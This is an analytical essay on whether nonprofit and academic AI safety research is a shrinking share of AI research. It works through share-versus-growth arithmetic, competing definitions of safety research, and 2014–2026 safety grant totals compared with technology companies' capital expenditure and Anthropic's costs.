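# Is nonprofit and academic AI safety research a shrinking share of AI research? Relative and absolute growth compared

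## What is counted, and how a growing field can be a shrinking share

AI safety research is meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Some of it takes place inside the companies that build those systems, including frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Universities and nonprofit organisations do much of the rest, and their work is called independent safety research. Most work in AI has some other purpose. Much of it is capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems more capable, and some of it applies existing systems in fields such as medicine and advertising.

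Independent safety research can grow every year and still become a smaller share of AI research if the rest of AI research grows faster. If safety research grows faster, its share rises, even if the field remains small. The rapid expansion of AI companies is therefore not enough to show that the share has fallen, and the question has to be checked against figures. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that publishes data on research, described the field as growing fast and yet "a drop in the bucket" of AI research. Both descriptions could be true whether the field's share was rising or falling.

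### Three ratios

The "share" in question could be any of three fractions:

- **a**: safety research, wherever it takes place, divided by all AI research;
- **b**: independent safety research divided by all safety research;
- **a × b**: independent safety research divided by all AI research.

The third is the product of the first two because the total for safety research cancels out. It also measures directly whether outside safety work is a shrinking part of AI research, but arguments about the subject often rest on b instead. If companies hire safety researchers faster than universities and nonprofits do, b falls, but outside work does not necessarily shrink as a share of AI research, as some invented numbers show.

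| | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 times |
| All safety research | 10 | 40 | 4 times |
| Independent safety research | 6 | 16 | 2.7 times |
| a | 1.0% | 2.0% | up |
| b | 60% | 40% | down |
| a × b | 0.6% | 0.8% | up |

In this example, company safety work grew from 4 units to 24, so independent researchers' share of safety research fell. Their share of AI research rose because their own work grew by a factor of 2.7 while AI research only doubled. This happens whenever independent safety research grows more slowly than safety research as a whole but faster than AI research. The opposite can happen if companies cut their safety teams while AI research keeps growing. Then b can rise while a × b falls, so independent work becomes a larger share of safety research but a smaller share of AI research.

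The value of b depends on whose work counts as independent. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for statistics on research and development, sorts research by the sector that performs it: business, government, higher education or private nonprofit. It tracks funding between sectors separately. By that method, a university project that an AI company pays for is independent research, because a university performs it. A count by source of funds would group the same project with the companies' research. Government institutes fall outside both groups, and adding them to either without disclosing it will change b.

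Multiplying a by b also requires that both use the same unit and the same definition of safety research. If a is calculated from publications and b from staff numbers, the product is meaningless.

### How a share changes

A share moves according to two growth rates:

next year's share = this year's share × (1 + safety growth) / (1 + AI growth)

Growth in safety research multiplies the numerator of the share and growth in AI research multiplies the denominator, so the share rises if safety research grows by a larger percentage than AI research and falls if it grows by a smaller one. The starting size of either field doesn't affect the direction. The same rule applies to b and a × b, using the growth rates of each ratio's own numerator and denominator.

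If safety research grows 30% a year and AI research grows 60%, safety's share shrinks by about 19% a year, since 1.3/1.6 is about 0.81. (Subtracting one growth rate from the other would overstate the loss as 30%.) After five years, safety research is 3.7 times larger, AI research is 10.5 times larger, and the share has fallen by about 65%, for example from 1% to 0.35%. People working in safety research would have seen budgets and staff nearly quadruple, and might well not notice that its share had fallen.

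Absolute growth is the increase in safety work measured by itself, which was large. Relative growth compares that increase with the growth of AI as a whole, and by this measure safety work was falling behind because it grew more slowly.

The same arithmetic applies to a growing share. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, applied it to computing power in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If two companies together hold 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. No share can pass 100%, so a part that keeps outgrowing the whole must eventually slow down or make the whole grow faster. A field at around 1% is far from that limit.

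### Growth, share and gap

Share also differs from the gap between two quantities, which can widen even as the share rises. Suppose safety research grows from 1 unit to 3 while AI research grows from 1,000 to 1,800. Safety research has grown 200% and AI research 80%, so safety's share rises from 0.10% to 0.17%. But the gap widens from 999 units to 1,797. Safety research would have had to reach 801 units to keep the gap at 999.

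Public health researchers face this problem when they compare disease rates in two groups. In *Measuring health disparities*, Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) worked out when the difference between two rates and their ratio move in opposite directions. Their practical example was infant mortality in the United States, where the absolute gap between Black and white infants fell by almost half between 1950 and 1988 while the relative difference grew. Both rates were falling, but the algebra also covers rising quantities and applies to research.

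If the smaller quantity is growing, its share of the larger one rises as long as the gap between them widens by less than the old gap multiplied by the smaller quantity's growth rate. In the example above, that limit is 999 × 200%, or 1,998 units. The gap widened by only 798, so the share rose. If AI research had reached 3,000 units instead of 1,800, the gap would have widened by exactly 1,998 and the share would have stayed at 0.10%.

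Moonesinghe and Beckles also calculated what happens when both quantities grow by random amounts, each between 0% and 100%. If the smaller one starts at 1/200 of the larger, the gap widens in 99.7% of cases, and in those cases the ratio is about as likely to improve as to get worse. So a widening gap between a tiny field and a huge one is close to inevitable and is very weak evidence about the tiny field's share.

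Percentage growth, share and gap are therefore different comparisons. Percentage growth compares safety research with its own past, and it can be very high for a small field. Going from one researcher to three, for example, is 200% growth. Share compares safety research with AI research at the same moment, while the gap is how many more units of work the larger side has. A claim that safety is "falling behind" may refer to the share or the gap, and it may be true of only one of them. Which comparison should worry people depends on how safety work reduces risk, which is a question for growth models.

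### Narrow and broad definitions of safety research

So far "safety research" has been a fixed number of units, but in practice someone has to decide which projects to count, and researchers disagree about this. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field.

One of the narrowest definitions comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers only research on catastrophes that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, such as extinction. Research on preventing self-driving cars from colliding, or on removing racial bias from systems that predict reoffending, counts only if it is part of a coherent plan to apply it to existential risk.

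Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a much wider boundary. They count a project as safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, including bias, privacy and misinformation. They want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, regardless of which community it comes from. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, also favours a wide definition. It treats robustness (whether a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) as safety work in their own right.

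There is also a case for the narrow boundary. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) objects that the dominant idea of safety leaves out racial harm, but uses a narrow definition to count papers because frontier developers use that definition to decide which risks require action. Silva also puts general work on reliability and explainability (methods for giving reasons for a system's outputs) in a separate category, because otherwise any paper that made a model more dependable could count as safety research.

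The narrow definitions include some work that the broad ones exclude. ETO uses a deliberately broad definition in its counts, centred on whether deployed systems do what they should with few harmful side effects. It includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but normally excludes research agendas and most public policy research. The Future of Life Institute, whose purpose is far narrower, expressly accepts an agenda that sets out technical problems and argues that solving them would lower existential risk. ETO acknowledges that the field has no objective boundary and asks readers to treat its figures as estimates.

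The definition of safety has a large effect on real counts. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted conference papers into safety and ethics, and included robustness and explainability in safety. Silva compared the two classifications on the papers both covered and found that they largely agreed about ethics. But most of the papers Roytburg and Miller counted as safety fell outside Silva's safety group. Silva attributes this mainly to the difference in definitions.

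A broader definition of safety research gives it a larger share of AI research, and can also reverse the trend. In the earlier invented table, safety research went from 10 to 40 units while AI research doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. Suppose those safety units were catastrophic-risk work only, and that fairness, robustness and explainability research went from 90 units to 120 over the same period. The narrow share doubles from 1% to 2%, but the broad share, which counts both kinds of work, falls from 10% to 8%. The definition also affects b. If universities do more of the fairness research than companies do, counting it makes the safety field look more independent.

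### What to divide by

Measuring AI research as a whole needs as much care as measuring nonprofit and academic safety research. Its size can be measured in papers, staff, research budgets or computing power. People often use capital expenditure as well, which is company spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips.

These totals include more than research. Epoch AI points out that the world's AI computing power also serves the customers of cloud companies and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Much of it goes to inference, the running of finished models for users. Even a single developer's spending on computing power is mixed, and Epoch AI separates OpenAI's for 2024 into training, inference and research. Dividing safety grants by a total of this kind therefore gives a figure that should not be called a share of research, though it may still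 be of interest as a sign of how large an industry safety work has to deal with.

The choice of denominator can determine whether safety funding rises or falls in relative terms. Suppose safety grants double while companies' research budgets grow by half and their capital expenditure triples. Safety funding then rises by a third relative to research budgets but falls by a third relative to capital expenditure.

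The OECD distinguishes headcount from full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount split among several people. Ten professors who each give one day a week to safety count as ten people but only two FTE. If a field grows mainly by attracting people like this, headcount will overstate its growth. Paper counts can rise simply because conferences get bigger, so Silva divides the number of safety papers by the total accepted in the same year. A paper count also gives a small theoretical note the same weight as an experiment that used a great deal of computing power.

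Evidence on the three ratios comes from grant records, company spending, headcounts, publication counts and estimates of computing power. Evidence on the separate question of when a falling share would do harm comes from growth models, race models (which describe developers competing to be first) and records of attempts to reserve resources for safety or slow AI development.

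## Grant records: how much outside funders spend on safety research

Foundations, wealthy donors and governments fund much of the safety research at universities and nonprofits, and many of them publish their grants. The records go back to 2014, when the field was tiny. They show how fast safety funding has grown, and therefore how fast AI spending would have to grow for safety's share to shrink, but calculating the share itself also requires figures for total AI spending.

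Nobody has tracked outside funders' spending on safety research in the same way over the whole period, so a long series has to combine estimates by different people. They defined safety research differently and often included work that isn't research.

### Joining the estimates, 2014 to 2026

The earliest figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The centre is a charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It estimated that safety work cost $1.75 million in 2014, when two institutes did almost all of it, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. For 2017 it forecast $10.5 million but called its data for that year "a very loose guess". (At least one later account gives the centre's 2017 figure as about $9 million.)

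These numbers cover organisations that aim to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They exclude related work in mainstream computer science. They overstate outside funding because they include spending by companies, estimated at roughly $300,000 per researcher. Several researchers left nonprofits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI in this period. Each move raised the total because companies paid more, even if the researcher kept doing the same work.

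*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates $40 million for 2019. 80,000 Hours based its estimate partly on grants made by Open Philanthropy, which has been the field's largest funder. Open Philanthropy often committed three or more years of money in one grant, so 80,000 Hours averaged its grants over 2017–2019. It guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year across several causes and assigned part of that to AI based on its impression. It didn't count companies' in-house work. The methods behind the 2017 and 2019 figures differ too much to give a reliable growth rate.

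McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (updated January 2025) draws directly on grant databases and puts total funding for 2024 at $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of this, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $13.2 million. The total also includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $9.9 million that OpenAI granted to outside researchers, whose work counts as independent under the OECD's method. McAleese counts only funding for work on risks from advanced AI, and excludes fairness, privacy and disinformation.

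Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has since published larger figures of its own. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion for 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Commitments are money that a funder has promised, often over several years. These are for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", where fieldbuilding means training, events and other ways of bringing people into the field.

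| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75M | Spending on existential risk from AI, companies included | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2015 | $3.28M | Same | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56M | Same | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5M | Same, forecast | Same |
| 2019 | $40M | Donors in effective altruism, partly a three-year average | 80,000 Hours |
| 2024 | $111.2M | Grants from the main funders and NSF | McAleese |
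| 2024 | $168M | One funder's commitments | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351M | Same | Same |
| 2026 | Over $1,000M | Same, expected | Same |

The field's spending almost doubled each year from 2014 to 2016. Growth then looks much slower, at about 23% a year from 2019 ($40 million) to 2024 ($111.2 million). The 2024 figure includes the NSF programme and two funds that AI companies set up, which 80,000 Hours' method would have left out. Without them, growth was about 17% a year. Coefficient's commitments then doubled in 2025 and will almost triple in 2026 if it meets its forecast.

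### One funder, several totals

The table has two figures for 2024, and the one for a single funder is larger than the one for the whole field. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) adds a third, putting the funder's technical AI safety giving at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Figures for Coefficient Giving's 2024 giving are therefore $46 million, $63.6 million or $168 million, depending on who counted and what they included.

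Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform where donors fund projects, gives a still larger figure for 2025, crediting Coefficient with $409 million. This is the sum of published grants from two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for catastrophic risks more generally ($85 million). Some of these grants support work very different from laboratory research. The *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, includes $3.39 million to the University of California, Berkeley, for a benchmark of AI systems' hacking ability, and $25.6 million in general support for BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety.

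The $157 million for technical safety is the most useful 2025 figure for counting research, though it will miss some research that Coefficient files under security. It is 45% of the wider $351 million total. Technical safety giving more than tripled in 2025, while the wider total doubled.

Grant databases also usually understate the latest year's spending because funders publish some grants late. Coefficient Giving usually lists a grant within a few months of making it, but sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it first, and it keeps a few grants private. In mid-October 2026, its two public lists showed about $287 million for the year so far, less than it had committed in August alone.

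Missing grants can make funding appear to fall when it is rising. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco (2025) charted grants across all effective altruist causes and at first found a steady decline since 2022. After readers pointed to other funders and to grants that Open Philanthropy had not yet published, Jacco added them and withdrew some of the early conclusions. One reader had warned that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

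Recorded totals for other funders also vary. McAleese recorded $19.86 million in grants of all kinds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, but the fund's own chart now shows $41 million, according to Manifund. Incomplete records may therefore explain part of the slow growth between 2019 and 2024.

### Adding up the main funders

Manifund's bulletin, as it stood on 1 November 2026, is the broadest current list of funders. It gives no totals, but its columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

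| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target from a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, with other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Fundraising plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommended grants |
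| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected result of first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants to 1 November, scaled to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Grants to 1 November, scaled to a year |
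| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly its predecessor's remaining money |
| **Sum** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

Both sums count some money twice because one funder passes it to another. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, so that money is in both rows. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. BlueDot now makes grants itself, after receiving $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. Even if all of BlueDot's giving came from Coefficient, these three overlaps would add up to about $16 million, under 1% of the 2026 sum. Manifund also expects the double counting to make little difference overall.

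The gaps in the 2025 column matter more, because they exaggerate growth. Astralis has no entry for 2025, although it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. GTR's foundation has no entry either, although it had been making grants since 2023. Other funders are missing from both columns, including the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025.

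Many of the 2026 figures are amounts that funders hope to spend. Longview, which advises large donors, once said that it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, but that page is no longer online, and Longview now says only that it expects a "substantially bigger" year than 2025. Macroscopic's figure is a ceiling for everything it funds, including animal welfare. Astralis had raised over $60 million by August and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year, but its goal of making $100 million in grants is for 2027.

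The 2026 entries for OpenAI, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt and GTR are based on targets, pledges, private information or Manifund's own estimates. Even if all seven gave nothing in 2026, the sum would still be $1.13 billion, twice the figure for 2025. That result depends heavily on Coefficient, which accounts for 72% of the 2025 sum and 54% of the 2026 one.

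The list also makes the funding look more varied than it is. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and contributing to Lightcone Commons. He gives this money separately, so it isn't counted twice, but three rows would be affected if he changed his mind.

These sums also cover policy work, international cooperation, security, career grants and general support for organisations, so none is a total for research alone. Manifund has tried to sort grants by subject in a separate database called Trace, which by November 2026 tracked $3.5 billion in AI safety funding across all years. But AI assigns most of Trace's subject tags, and where a funder doesn't report its grants, Manifund enters a guess. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, individual grants make up only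 9% of the $47 million in Trace.

### Commitments and payments

Most current totals count a grant in full in the year it was promised, although researchers can't spend the money until it arrives. When the Centre for Effective Altruism counted grants that the Future of Life Institute had awarded in 2015, it instead assumed that recipients would spend none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

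Coefficient's recent grants show how large the difference can be. In 2026 its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together these add about $138 million to commitments. Spread evenly, they would pay for about $58 million of work a year. (A $160 million grant for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is larger than both together.)

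Suppose Coefficient pays each commitment in three equal yearly parts, starting in the year it makes the commitment. In 2026 it would pay a third of the combined $168 million, $351 million and $1 billion, or about $506 million, which is about half the $1 billion headline figure. If new commitments stayed at $1 billion in 2027, payments would still rise by more than half, to about $784 million. Researchers' budgets can therefore keep growing for a while after new commitments level off, and a cut in new grants would take time to reach them.

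Funders do not always spend what they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that this funding seems not to have materialised and that the plan is no longer on the fund's website. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lowered the recommended total for its main 2026 round by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it.

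Adding recipients' announcements to funders' own totals would count some money twice. For example, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and its supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The second-largest entry for 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It needs separate treatment because its plans are very large and it has not yet published its safety grants.

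In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" and would announce them soon. It also planned to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the following year. The resilience programme covers the safety of AI models as well as biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. The rest of the foundation's money goes to areas such as curing diseases and support for civil society. Counting the full $1 billion as safety funding would therefore overstate how much the foundation spends on safety.

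By late September the foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes, according to a news report that Manifund cites. It had approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. The $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, so the foundation could meet it long before recipients receive the money.

On 1 November the foundation still had not published a list of its AI resilience grants or given safety researchers a way to apply. Manifund's estimate of $250 million is well above the $130 million the foundation has described, and nobody outside the foundation yet knows how much of either sum will pay for research on AI models. A cautious count should leave this row out until the grants are public, which makes the 2026 total about $1.6 billion.

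### Public money

Governments are harder to add to the series. Their programmes run for several years, mix safety with other subjects and sometimes include private money.

In the United States, NSF announced $20 million for research on safe AI systems over 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it. Adding the programme to Open Philanthropy's total grants therefore counts that $5 million twice. McAleese puts NSF's budget for computer science at about $1 billion a year, so the programme's $10 million a year was equal to about 1% of it. Grant records rarely allow safety funding to be compared with a total in this way, but the 1% covers only one programme. Under a broad definition of safety, the share would be higher because it would include ordinary NSF grants for work on robustness or transparency.

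A newer programme, AI Forge, funds university-led research on interpretability, robustness, assurance and control, meaning keeping AI systems within limits set by people. NSF runs it with DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, and both work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI systems. The second call offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million, to US universities only. Manifund gives no total budget, but seven awards of that size would exceed what the earlier NSF programme spent in a year.

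In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute. The institute employs its own researchers, so only the money it passes on to universities and nonprofits pays for independent research. It passes on this money mainly through the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as people intend.

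Public money funds only part of the project. Its other backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The amount each backer contributed has not been published. Adding the full £27 million to Manifund's table would count some philanthropic money twice, while leaving it out would omit the contributions from the government and the companies.

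In 2022 the UK's public research funder announced £117 million for centres to train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. "Responsible and trustworthy" AI was one priority, alongside areas such as health, agriculture and defence. Some of these students will do safety research under a broad definition, but very few will under a narrow one.

McAleese estimated that universities contribute about $1 million a year beyond the grants of safety funders, excluding the NSF programme. The model's range was $220,000 to $64 million, mainly because it was unclear how many academics outside the effective altruism movement to include. The top of that range would have raised the 2024 total of $111.2 million by more than half. Grant records cover specialist donors much better than they cover safety research paid for from ordinary university budgets.

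### China

China is the extreme case of that weakness. None of the 13 funders in Manifund's table is Chinese, and Astralis, which has British and Swedish branches, is the only one whose profile mentions wanting to build up safety work in China. Manifund's own grant pages include $12,000 in seed funding for AI Governance Exchange, which focuses on China. On this evidence, philanthropy pays for very little independent safety research in China.

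The evidence is thin, though, because these lists mostly cover American and European funders and could easily miss a Chinese donor. They also miss state money that reaches Chinese universities through ordinary research budgets. A count of philanthropic grants would therefore put China's independent safety research near zero even if its universities did a great deal of it. The international totals above mainly reflect Western funding, and their growth is weak evidence about research in China.

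### From dollars to research

Even complete grant records measure what research costs, and that cost is rising. Coefficient Giving encourages recipients to plan for more computing power and for higher salaries to compete for talented staff. If an organisation's grant doubles while its cost per researcher rises by half, it can employ only a third more people. Some of the growth in funding since 2024 will have gone to these higher costs.

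Grant records probably understate how much independent safety research exists, because universities often pay for professors' salaries and buildings from general budgets, and this spending rarely appears in lists of safety grants. The records probably also overstate how fast this research has grown in the past two years.

The grant records are still good enough to work out how fast AI spending must grow for outside safety funding to be a shrinking share. That funding grew by roughly 17% to 23% a year between 2019 and 2024, so its share fell if AI spending grew faster. In 2025 Coefficient's commitments grew by 109%. If the rest of outside funding kept pace, the safety share fell that year only if AI spending grew by more than 109%. On Coefficient's forecast for 2026, AI spending would have to grow by at least 185% for the share to fall. Payments rise more slowly than commitments after a jump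 like this, so AI spending would not have to grow as fast to outpace the money researchers actually receive.

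## Financial comparison: safety grants against AI company spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta build many of the data centres that AI runs on, and their capital expenditure is a common measure of the industry's size. They spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025, and they expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. Safety grants grew faster in both 2024 and 2025, so by this measure outside safety funding is a rising share of AI spending, though it started from a very low level.

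The 2025 figure comes from Tom's Hardware, which used the Financial Times' count. The 2026 range comes from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the companies' own forecasts. Fitzgerald also reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. The table compares these totals with Coefficient Giving's commitments, which cover one funder and use the same definition in all three years.

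| Year | Coefficient Giving's commitments | Capital expenditure of the four companies | Commitments as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168M | About $250B | 0.07% |
| 2025 | $351M | About $410B | 0.09% |
| 2026 (expected) | Over $1,000M | $720–740B | 0.14% |

The percentage doubled in two years because commitments grew about sixfold while capital expenditure roughly tripled. From 2025 to 2026, commitments grow by a factor of 2.8 and capital expenditure by 1.8. Coefficient will still commit only about $1.40 for every $1,000 the four companies invest, and the dollar gap nearly tripled over the same two years.

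Errors in the capital expenditure figures are too small to reverse this result. One Turkish count, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), gives $496.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026, while Fitzgerald gives over $515 billion. Leaving out other big spenders matters more. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026. Adding all of this to the 2026 total and nothing to 2025 would still leave the percentage at 0.12%, above the 2025 level.

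Coefficient's forecast is the less reliable figure. The percentage would fall if Coefficient committed less than about $625 million in 2026, but that looks unlikely because it committed more than half of that amount in August alone.

Counting different grants changes the size of the percentage more than the direction of its trend. Coefficient's technical safety giving alone was 0.02% of capital expenditure in 2024 and 0.04% in 2025. Grants from the 13 funders on Manifund's list total 0.14% in 2025 and 0.25% in 2026, but the list is missing some 2025 figures, which exaggerates the rise.

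### Earlier start years and actual payments

Outside safety funding probably fell relative to the four companies' capital expenditure between 2019 and 2024. Estimates of that funding rose from $40 million to $111.2 million, a factor of 2.8, but the companies' spending appears to have grown faster. Their annual reports show roughly $70 billion in purchases of property and equipment in 2019, and the ratio would have held steady only if they had spent about $90 billion that year. This result is uncertain because the two safety totals used different methods and the $70 billion leaves out leased equipment. But Coefficient's expected 2026 commitments are 25 times the 2019 estimate for the whole field, while capital expenditure is about ten times its 2019 level, so the later rise in the ratio more than makes up for any earlier fall.

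Counting payments instead of commitments makes the grants a smaller share of capital expenditure, and that share grows more slowly. If, as before, Coefficient pays each commitment in three equal yearly parts, and if it committed as much in 2023 as in 2024, it would have paid out about $229 million in 2025 and $506 million in 2026, or 0.06% and 0.07% of capital expenditure. This share rises by about a quarter, while the share based on commitments rises by 60%. The payment share would have fallen only if Coefficient's 2023 commitments had been about twice those of 2024.

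Payments are also the fairer basis because AI companies make long-term commitments too, and comparing a funder's multi-year promises with a single year of a company's spending overstates the funder's relative spending. Anthropic's contracts for chips, data centres and other computing capacity could cost it as much as $807 billion over about ten years, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is more than the four large companies will invest in 2026, though some of the agreements are conditional and the final cost could be lower.

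### Why capital expenditure is a poor measure of research

Capital expenditure pays for chips, buildings, power supply, cooling and networks, much of which serves cloud customers and social media users rather than researchers. It also includes the full cost of a data centre when a company builds it, though researchers and customers will use the centre for years.

Capital expenditure also leaves out much research spending, including researchers' pay. It includes companies that rent computing power, such as Anthropic, only indirectly, through the data centres their suppliers build.

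A better denominator would be what companies spend on AI research and development, including staff and the computing power used for experiments and training. The large technology companies publish research and development budgets, but these cover all their products. The evidence for frontier developers is patchy. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development, including training. Coefficient's commitments that year equalled about 3.4% of the $5 billion, fifty times the percentage for capital expenditure. The $5 billion covers only one company's computing, so the percentage would be much lower if it were based on total spending by all developers.

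Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion, and the operating loss shrank from $2.14 billion to $693 million. Adding each loss to that period's revenue shows that total operating costs rose from $3.3 billion to about $17 billion.

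| Spending | Growth from 2025 to 2026 | Change in Coefficient's commitments relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2.8 times | |
| Capital expenditure of the four companies | 1.8 times | Up 60% |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs (first half) | 3.8 times | Down 26% |
| Anthropic's total operating costs (first half) | 5.1 times | Down 45% |

The same grants are therefore a rising percentage of what the largest companies spend on building, but a falling percentage of what one frontier developer, Anthropic, spends. Anthropic is a poor stand-in for the industry because it is a single company in a year of exceptional growth. Its costs also include running its model, Claude, for customers, which must account for much of the increase, since revenue is up 14-fold.

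Anthropic's research computing grew more slowly than safety grants only if research's share of its computing costs fell by more than about a quarter. A fall from 75% to 55% would be enough, but a fall from 75% to 60% would not. A drop of more than a quarter is quite plausible given the growth in sales, so Anthropic's total costs don't show whether safety funding is growing faster or slower than research spending at frontier developers.

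Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Coefficient's new grant to Redwood Research is worth about $35 million a year, which would cover less than one day of that spending.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Safety grants and AI company spending are increasingly linked, because the fortunes that fund the grants include shares in those companies.

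Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. Observer puts the assets of their foundation, Good Ventures, at about $10 billion. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million of Coefficient's 2025 giving. That was up to a fifth of its total across all causes.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* (The Straits Times) reports that the fund, the founders' pledge and a scheme that matches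 employees' donations would together dedicate roughly 20% of the company to public purposes. At the IPO price, that is about $300 billion.

In the best-known projection of the effect on philanthropy, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of those assets each year, they would give away roughly $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends, Coefficient chief executive Alexander Berger said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). That would add about 6% to the $617.2 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

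Even 5 per cent of the $37 billion would give AI safety $1.85 billion, as much as all 13 funders on Manifund's list together expect to give in 2026. But nobody knows what share the field will receive. Nonprofits working on global health, poverty and animal welfare are preparing to approach the same donors, and Anthropic has named the effects of AI on jobs as one focus of its fund.

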